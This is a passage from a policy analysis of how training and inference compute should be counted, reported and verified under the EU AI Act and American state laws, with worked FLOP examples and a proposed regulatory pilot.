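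The study's other worked case is Tülu 405B, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and here the amounts are tiny. The institute used preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to prefer the better one. Several models, including Tülu itself, answered a set of prompts, and another model graded the answers. During training, the institute compared Tülu with a frozen earlier copy of itself, which had to process the same answers. The copy took two operations per parameter for each token and the updates took six:

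8 × (4.05 × 10^11 parameters) × (1.5 × 10^8 tokens) ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP

The original model's training took roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 80,000 times as much. Preference tuning raised Tülu's average score on a set of tests from 58.2 to 61.2.

Erben and colleagues leave writing and grading the answers out of the Tülu figure because other developers could use the same graded answers to train their own models. This makes little difference for Tülu, since generating ten times as many tokens as the institute trained on would have taken only about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. How unused answers are counted matters much more for a large reinforcement learning run. The study's annex lets developers exclude computation whose outputs never feed into an update. Read literally, that would remove nine tenths of the generation in the example where the developer keeps one answer in ten, and cut the counted total by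 more than two thirds.

Erben and colleagues would also excuse developers from tracking in detail any operations that together make up less than 20% of training compute. They chose this figure because it is about as large as the error in the estimates. If reinforcement learning takes a fifth of a model's training compute, the ratios above imply that generation takes 5% to 15% of the total. A developer could then leave generation untracked unless regulators specifically asked about it.

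### Synthetic data and Recital 111

Developers also use models to write training data in advance, in quantities large enough for pre-training. For example, a reasoning model might write many proofs and programs, and the developer would check them and train a new model on the ones that work. This synthetic data stays useful after the model that wrote it has changed, unlike answers in a reinforcement learning cycle.

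Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. They compare this data to human-written text, which developers use without counting the effort of writing it, and they don't want a company that generates its own data to report a higher total than one that buys the same data. They also doubt that anyone could audit the figure, because an auditor can't easily tell which model wrote a piece of text or how many drafts the developer threw away. For example, UltraFeedback, a public set of graded answers, came from 17 models, many of them closed, whose compute is unknown.

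Recital 111 of the AI Act conflicts with the position of Erben and colleagues, because it names "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning" among the activities that count toward the training total. They acknowledge the conflict but keep their recommendation. The comparison with human-written text also has a weakness. If the training total is supposed to indicate how capable a model might be, it shouldn't matter much whether someone else could reuse the data, because the model benefits either way.

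The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) largely follow the recital. As a general rule, they tell developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes the forward passes used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, even if the developer discarded most of that data. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, all 100 count, because the developer couldn't have selected the ten without the rest.

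| Computation | Joint Research Centre study | Commission guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that a model learns from in reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Discarded answers | Apparently doesn't count | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Doesn't count if the data is reusable | Counts |
| Generating public synthetic data | Doesn't count | Need not count |
| Training a separate model to teach or score the main one | Usually doesn't count | Need not count |
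| Safety tests and failed experiments | Doesn't count | Need not count |

The choice of rule can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. The 70-billion-parameter model takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. Suppose that 3 trillion of those tokens are private synthetic data from a model of the same size, and that the developer kept one in ten of the tokens it generated. Generating all 30 trillion took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is still 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP under the study's rule, but 1.05 × 10^25 under the Commission's, just above the threshold.

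If the developer published the synthetic data, the total would apparently fall back to 6.3 × 10^24. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. That reason is sensible for anyone who downloads the data, but the guidelines make no exception for the company that generated it, which knows where it came from.

They also don't mention using models to filter human-written text. Ord suggests that a developer could have a model assess every document in its training data and discard the poor ones. If the 70-billion-parameter model read 30 trillion tokens to select the best 15 trillion, this would take another 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the Commission's general rule, this compute seems to count, since better data makes a better model, but Erben and colleagues would exclude it as data preparation. A developer could keep this compute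 small by filtering with a much smaller model.

The Commission uses the broad count only to decide whether a model exceeds the systemic-risk threshold and for models already in that class. For all other models, its definition of training compute covers only operations that contribute directly to parameter updates. If an 8-billion-parameter model is trained on a trillion private tokens written by a 70-billion-parameter model, the updates take 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP and writing the text takes 1.4 × 10^23, nearly three times as much. Under the narrow definition, the small model's training figure leaves out most of the compute used to produce it. Reporting inference during training separately would therefore add the most information for small models trained on larger models' answers, which are among the models that training thresholds are most likely to miss.

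### Data from other companies' models

The rule on private synthetic data applies whether the data comes from a developer's own model or another company's. A developer that pays for a trillion tokens of answers from a competitor's model, and keeps them private, should count the compute the competitor used to generate them. It need not count the compute used to train the competitor's model.

The developer usually can't calculate this figure, because it doesn't know how many active parameters a closed model has. If the model has between 50 billion and 200 billion, generating the trillion tokens took between 10^23 and 4 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer that buys a finished dataset also may not know how much data the seller discarded.

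The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, a draft from April 2025, addressed this problem by expressly allowing reasonable estimates where the data came from another company's model or a third party, as long as developers documented their method. The final annex on counting compute has no such passage. Developers can use any method for the whole estimate if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30%, and they should record their assumptions and uncertainties. This is probably good enough for most large models, because bought data accounts for a small part of the total. It works less well for a small model trained mainly on a competitor's answers, where the uncertain part could exceed the rest of the total.

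### Whether the Commission has revised its guidelines

The Commission reserved the right to amend or withdraw the guidelines as technology changes, but it doesn't appear to have changed the counting rules by late August 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from July, describes the same rules as those of 2025, although it gives two conflicting dates for the guidelines, 18 July 2026 and 28 April 2026. In May 2026, the European Commission's page still gave July 2025 as the publication date. In August, the Swedish version still introduced the guidelines as preparation for duties that would begin in August 2025.

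The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that left out the compute used to generate private synthetic data would be taking a risk.

### The American definitions

California's SB 53 counts later modifications to a model, including reinforcement learning, towards its compute threshold. Reinforcement learning requires generating answers, so the natural reading is that this inference counts. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data. A company could argue that generating the data was a separate activity before the training run, and a regulator could argue that it was part of training. Unlike the EU, California has no recital that settles the question.

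New York's RAISE Act is similar to the Californian law, so it probably leaves the same doubt about synthetic data. The same model could therefore have a higher compute total in Europe than in either state. This would matter most for a model just below 10^26 operations before its developer counts the compute used to generate synthetic data.

### Reinforcement learning's share of training compute

The amount of inference included in the training figure depends heavily on how much of the training is reinforcement learning. The AI Office's consultation draft of April 2025 still described pre-training as the "vast majority" of training compute for the most advanced models, which was fair for models from the previous year. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on chosen examples took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of its pre-training compute.

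The split between pre-training and later stages is different for reasoning models. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate by Ege Erdil of Epoch AI that about 20% of DeepSeek-R1's training compute went to the stages after pre-training. For Grok 4, released in July 2025, Ord cites a report by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, or about 10^26 FLOP. The next table combines these estimates with the two ratios for generation and treats all compute after pre-training as reinforcement learning.

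| Model | Reinforcement learning's share of training compute | Inference's share if every answer is used | Inference's share if one answer in ten is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 20% | 5% | 15% |
| Grok 4 | About 50% | 13% | 38% |

For Grok 4, this would mean between 2.5 × 10^25 and 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP of inference during training, which alone exceeds the European threshold. These figures are rough because both estimates are second-hand and neither company has published how many of its model's answers it trained on. If the report about Grok 4 refers to chip-hours, the share of operations could be well below 50%.

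Public estimates for the leading models of 2026 seem to be lacking. Erben and colleagues observed in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only reasoning-model developer to have shared details of its training methods or how it divided its compute. Two models from different companies are also too few to establish a trend. Ord thinks the large investment in Grok 4 didn't improve its performance much, perhaps because reinforcement learning is very inefficient for the most advanced models, and this might discourage other companies from spending as much.

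If developers keep expanding reinforcement learning, the training figure will reflect it. For a model that starts with equal amounts of pre-training and reinforcement learning, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training compute 5.5 times. Inference would then make up between 23% and 70% of the total. Training thresholds would cover more reasoning models without any change in the law, which weakens the argument that the thresholds ignore inference. The training figure would still leave out the compute used when a developer trains a model modestly and then runs it at great length for customers.

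### The inference that remains uncounted

Recital 111 covers only what happens before deployment, so it excludes serving customers, which is the largest uncounted category. The reinforcement learning example above used 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP to generate ten million long answers. The same model would use about as much in five hours if it served customers a trillion tokens a day.

Compute used for safety tests does not count towards the training total because the tests are meant to diagnose problems, not to improve the model. Most of the work that employees do with a finished model does not count either. The European Commission expects developers to notify it of models that they train with a view to placing them on the market, so a company that develops a model purely for internal use might never report even the inference that would count towards the threshold.

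The guidelines do not clearly cover AI agents that do research. Developers need not count exploratory research or failed experiments if these improve a model only through "lessons learnt by humans". The Commission evidently had in mind a researcher who runs trials and then designs a better training method. If an agent runs the trials and writes the new training code, the lessons are no longer learnt only by humans. Under a literal reading of the general rule, developers might then have to count the agent's inference in the next model's training total. The Commission probably did not intend this, and a developer would have trouble deciding which of thousands of agents had contributed to which model.

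A similar question arises when a company trains a new model on some of the answers it has served to customers. Those answers are private text written by a model, so the compute used to generate them arguably belongs in the new model's training total. But the company would have used that compute anyway to serve its customers. If it reported inference for customers as well as training compute, the same operations could appear in both figures.

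Developers could show how much inference their training totals already contain by breaking them down. For each model, a developer would report how many tokens it generated for training, including discarded ones, how many it used in updates, and how many active parameters the generating models had. In the reinforcement learning example with one answer in ten used, those numbers would be 200 billion, 20 billion and 70 billion. An official could then calculate that generation took 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP and the updates took 8.4 × 10^21. Tokens from other companies' models would need a separate line, marked as an estimate.

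Measuring how much inference is uncounted would require company-wide totals for the same period, with customer use separated from internal use. The company would need to label answers it later used for training so that nobody counted them twice. It would be most informative to divide internal use between agents working on AI research and everything else, because the guidelines are least clear about whether those agents' inference counts as training.

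## Whether reported figures could be compared and checked

Even if two developers categorized all their inference correctly, their totals might not be comparable, because the EU's form lets each developer choose which task to measure and how. Those choices can change a figure tenfold.

### One job, counted five ways

Suppose two companies offer the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples as a programming assistant. A customer submits the same 20,000 tokens of code to each and asks for a repair. At each company, the model reads the code once and writes five possible repairs of 10,000 tokens each. A second model, with 8 billion parameters, then reads the code and all five repairs and picks one to return. The companies do the same work, but they may include different parts of it in the compute figures they report.

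| What the company counts | FLOP for the job |
|---|---|
| The tokens in the returned answer | 1.4 × 10^15 |
| Also the customer's code | 4.2 × 10^15 |
| Also the four discarded attempts | 9.8 × 10^15 |
| Also attention | 1.4 × 10^16 |
| Also the second model | 1.5 × 10^16 |

A company that counts only the compute used for the returned answer reports about a tenth as much as one that counts all the compute used, and both could describe their figures honestly. If the second model were as large as the first, the gap would be about seventeenfold.

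A company that calculates compute from its chip usage instead of its token counts could also use the chips' peak speed for the wrong numerical precision, which might halve its figure for the whole job to about 7 × 10^15 FLOP.

Other differences reflect how much compute companies actually use. If one company gives the model 100,000 tokens of the customer's code instead of 20,000, the full count rises to 5.0 × 10^16 FLOP, more than half of it for attention. That is over three times as much compute for the same request, which a regulator would want to know. Good counting rules would preserve this difference while removing the ones in the table.

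### What a standard would have to fix

A standard would have to settle the workload, the setting, the counting method and the period.

For a benchmark figure, the workload should be a published set of tasks, with the same prompts for every developer. The EU form's example of generating 100,000 tokens is too loose because it doesn't specify how long each text is. For a total, the workload is a list of services, and the standard would have to specify whether a developer includes requests that a cloud company handles on its behalf.

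The setting covers the reasoning level, the limits on tokens and attempts, and the tools the model may use. It should also require companies to start each test with an empty cache. Otherwise a company that ran the programming job twice could reuse the cached computation for the code the second time and report 2.8 × 10^15 FLOP less.

The counting method would have to cover every row of the table, as well as text that a service retrieves from its cache and draft tokens that the main model rejects. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all training operations equally, whatever their precision, and ignoring minor ones such as normalisation. Both rules would work for inference. Their guidance builds on a 2024 document from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, so companies have agreed on counting rules before. They had fewer points to settle then, because training has no customers, caches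 or discarded answers to customers' questions.

The reporting period matters most for totals. A company whose inference grew tenfold between January and December could report the same annual total as one whose inference stayed flat. Monthly figures would show the difference. Developers also change their models during the year, so they should state which version each figure describes.

### Who holds the records

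A developer that serves its own model has the token counts, number of active parameters and chip time needed to calculate inference compute. Its customers also have some of this data. According to *Beyond Training*, providers send a count of input, output and reasoning tokens with each response. An auditor could compare a sample of customers' records with the developer's. This wouldn't work for internal deployment, where only the developer has the records.

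Companies may not keep detailed records for long. OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse for 30 days by default, and some customers can opt out of data retention entirely. Google keeps similar logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. Billing totals presumably last longer, but they may not show which requests used several attempts. A company would have to add up its compute throughout the year, because it might be unable to reconstruct the figure afterwards.

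When a cloud company serves someone else's model, the cloud company counts the tokens, while the developer knows the model's design. Under the simplest rule, whoever runs the chips would report the tokens, and the developer would supply the compute per token. This would also stop both companies from reporting the same requests.

National totals would be harder to produce, because a person in one country may send a request to a company based in a second, which processes it in a third. *Beyond Training* found that providers' regional records show where a request entered the service and where the provider routed it, but not which physical chips processed it. A regulator that wanted a figure for its own country would have to specify whether to count compute by the location of the customer, the company or the data centre.

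Whoever runs an open-weight model holds the records of its use. Commercial hosts can count tokens, but people who run the model on their own machines have no shared monitoring system. Some networks also split one request among computers with different owners, so no single operator has the full record. The developer could still measure the model's inference compute on a standard benchmark, but any total it reported would cover only its own service, which might be a small part of a popular open-weight model's use.

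### Comparing two estimates

Regulators can check a training figure by comparing the parameter-based estimate with the hardware-based one. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average, and usually by no more than a factor of two. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence that a developer had broken the rules.

Inference compute is harder to check than training compute. A training run is one long job, usually on chips set aside for it, while an inference service runs models of several sizes on chips that may be busy at noon and nearly idle at night. An estimate based on hardware therefore depends on how heavily the chips were used, which is uncertain. An estimate based on token counts depends on how much text came from the cache and how many tokens went to each model.

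Suppose a company reports that it used 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP in a day on 10,000 H100 chips. At full speed, those chips could have performed 8.6 × 10^23 operations, so the report implies a utilisation of 16%. That is plausible, but so are 8% and 32%, which half and double the reported figure would imply. Comparing the reported figure with the chips' maximum would therefore miss an error of a factor of two, though it would catch a figure ten times too high, because the chips couldn't have done that much work.

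The company could narrow this range by measuring its own utilisation. It could also run a known workload on a few chips, record the chip time, and use the result to predict the chip time its logged requests should have taken. If the prediction matched the chip time it recorded for the month, the token counts would be more credible.

Even close agreement between the two estimates shows only that a company's figures are consistent, because both rely on data from that company. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that training figures have the same weakness. They think the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware to verify the figures directly.

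### Bills, power meters and chip counters

Cloud companies' records are a more independent source. They already include the type of chip, the number of chip-hours, the network layout and the power draw, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this kind of monitoring as possible today. The records give an upper limit on the computation a customer could have done. They don't cover machines that a developer owns, and if a customer uses several cloud companies, each has only part of the record. When the developer and the cloud company are the same firm, as with Google, the records aren't independent.

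A ceiling on total computation doesn't show how much of it was inference. Software can infer the type of work from patterns in power use and network traffic. In one set of tests, it recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but those tests assumed a cooperative customer. The task was also to distinguish training from other computing, which is easier than working out how a cluster's time was divided between reinforcement learning and serving customers, because both involve generating text.

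European regulators would also have difficulty getting cloud records, since about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary alternative in which a developer asks its cloud company to confirm the figures. This would suit a reporting duty well, because an honest developer would gain credibility with little effort.

Electricity use is a weaker check. Data centres already meter their power, and a large training run produces a high, steady load. Training the open model BLOOM, for example, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. A regulator could use meter readings to confirm roughly how many chips were running, but chips also draw power while waiting for data from memory, as they often do when generating text. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other heavy computing, such as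 climate simulation, for AI training. Energy figures could therefore reveal a very large discrepancy in a company's total, but they couldn't confirm the compute used for a single model.

Counting operations on the chip would avoid many of these problems. The H100 already has counters for this, though NVIDIA designed them for finding faults rather than for regulation. By one estimate, chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and another four years to get them into widespread use. On that schedule, regulators couldn't rely on them until sometime between late 2031 and 2034.

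A company's engineers and accountants can also check its reported figures. They would know if it had left out a large service, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act.

### Existing tools and dishonest operators

*Beyond Training*, Samar Ansari's review from September 2026, is the broadest survey of tools for overseeing inference. Ansari examined 20 mechanisms, using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and concluded that 15 rely on technology in commercial use today. A second reviewer independently rated seven of the 20, giving five the same rating as Ansari and the other two a rating one step more cautious.

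Most of the 15 mechanisms have little to do with measuring compute. These include filters on a model's output, limits on what agents may do, and ways to suspend a customer's access. Only two directly record how much work a model does, and both are kinds of token count that all four companies already keep. Large providers could therefore produce token-based figures soon. Energy monitoring for individual requests received the lowest rating, "speculative".

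Ansari also warns that a tool can be ready for use without providing assurance. Almost all the mechanisms depend on the company that runs the model to operate them honestly. Ansari rated each mechanism against dishonest operators at three levels of capability. Only 11 of the 60 ratings were adequate, and none of those were for the most capable operators, such as states. The ratings are one researcher's judgements, not test results.

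Cryptography might eventually reduce this dependence on trust. Secure areas on a chip can produce evidence of which model gave an answer, and Ansari expects companies to be able to offer this for inference within two to three years. Mathematical proofs that a model performed a stated computation exist for small models but are still orders of magnitude too slow and expensive for the largest ones. Evidence of which model ran would help confirm the compute per token, but an auditor would still need a complete count of the tokens.

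Training figures also rest on developers' own reports, so a demand for perfect verification would rule out the existing thresholds too. How much checking is enough depends on what the figure is used for. A company that would face costly safety duties above a certain number has a strong reason to report a lower one. If the figure triggers nothing, the company gains little by misstating it and risks a fine for misleading the regulator. The checks available now may be good enough for figures that trigger nothing, at least among large companies with reputations to protect.

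### What reporting would cost

Inference figures can reveal trade secrets. A benchmark figure reveals the number of active parameters, as the EU's form already does. A total can also reveal sales. A competitor who knows the size of the 70-billion-parameter model and learns that it used 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP in a day can work out that it processed about a trillion tokens. At an average price of $1 per million tokens, that would mean about $365 million a year in revenue, and monthly figures would show how fast revenue was growing.

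Erben and colleagues consider utilisation less sensitive than a model's design or the size of its training data. That may be true of training, but utilisation largely determines what it costs to serve a customer, so a rival could use it to estimate a company's profit margin. Reporting the longest reasoning a company allows reveals little, since customers can often see that limit already.

The risk to privacy depends on how much detail regulators want. Compute totals reveal no prompts, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal for cloud companies to track large customers by chip-hours, which requires no access to data or code. The risk arises when officials ask what the compute was used for, as they would under the monitoring that Caputo describes. *Beyond Training* compares monitoring individual requests to communications surveillance and considers it unsettled whether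 European privacy law would allow enough monitoring for effective enforcement.

Even a table of totals could expose someone if it were too detailed. If only one laboratory in a country used a model for very large biology tasks, the table's line for those tasks would describe that laboratory's research. Statistical offices handle this by withholding categories with very few members, and an AI regulator could do the same. Auditors could check a sample of token counts without seeing the text.

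The paperwork should be manageable for a large provider. A company reporting monthly totals for 20 model versions in three categories of use would file 720 numbers a year. Labelling requests correctly would be harder, especially when the same internal agent writes product code and runs research experiments. Regulators should also avoid asking for logs from every chip. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so Erben and colleagues suggest accepting averages for the whole cluster.

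A small company that buys access to someone else's model would struggle to report FLOP, because it doesn't know the model's size. It could report tokens, but its supplier already has that number, so the duty to report should fall on the supplier.

### Public figures, private filings and ranges

Regulators could collect the same figure in several ways:

| Form of disclosure | Main advantage | Main drawback |
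|---|---|---|
| Public release | Researchers and customers can compare companies and spot mistakes | Competitors learn about model design and sales |
| Regular confidential filing | Officials can follow trends without asking | Outsiders can't check the figures, and a leak would be costly |
| Disclosure on request | Less information leaves the company | Officials may not know when to ask |
| Reporting in ranges | Hides exact size and sales | Can hide real changes |

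Ranges can be combined with any of the other three, but their width determines how much they reveal. The company in the sales example uses about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP a month. If it reported only that the figure was between 10^24 and 10^25, a competitor could learn little about its revenue. But the company's inference could grow eightfold, from 1.1 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24, without changing the reported range. Narrower ranges, each covering about a threefold increase, would reveal that growth.

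The range should also match the accuracy of the measurement. Two significant figures make sense for a fixed benchmark, where the number of tokens is known and the arithmetic is simple. For a company's total, the hardware check may be accurate only to within a factor of several, so two significant figures would imply precision that nobody could confirm.

Disclosure on request, the EU's present system, works best for questions about one model, such as how the inference compute used in its safety tests compares with what it uses in service. It is poorly suited to monitoring internal inference, because a regulator would need the figures to notice the sudden rise that would prompt a request. Regular confidential filings would work better for that. Public release is most useful for inference budgets and for benchmark figures on open-weight models, whose size is already public. For closed models,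 a regulator could publish a combined total for several companies, as long as no one company accounted for most of it.

### A pilot

A six-month pilot could settle whether companies can produce usable figures. It would need three or four developers, a cloud company that serves other developers' models, and a commercial host of open-weight models. The AI Office or a national institute could run it with an independent auditor.

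In the first half, every participant would run the same open-weight model on the same tasks and calculate the compute under a draft standard, without seeing the others' answers. The tasks would include long contexts, repeated attempts and calls to a second model, because the counts in the programming example diverged on these. The model's design is public, so the auditor could calculate the correct figure with a profiler, a program that counts a model's operations. A reasonable target would be for every participant's figure to fall within 30% of the correct one, the margin that the European Commission allows for training estimates. If any figure fell outside that margin, the organisers would revise the rules and repeat the test once.

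In the second half, each company would file three monthly totals for one of its models, divided into customer use, internal use and producing training material. It would calculate each total twice, once from tokens and once from chip time. The auditor would compare the results with cloud bills where possible and recount a few randomly chosen hours from token logs that contained no text. Agreement within a factor of two would match what researchers have found for training compute.

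Companies in the pilot would record how many staff hours the reporting took. The auditor would try to work out each model's size and revenue from the filings alone, to see how much the filings revealed. Officials would write down beforehand what they hoped to learn, such as whether internal use was growing faster than customer use, and check afterwards whether they could learn it from the figures. Because volunteers have little reason to cheat, the pilot would test the counting rules but not companies' honesty.

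If the companies' figures didn't match even for the shared model, regulators should ask for limits on tokens and attempts instead of FLOP. If the shared test worked but the totals didn't, they could require a standard benchmark figure and collect totals only in wide ranges. If both worked, the remaining objections to regular reports would be about cost and confidentiality, which the pilot would also have measured.
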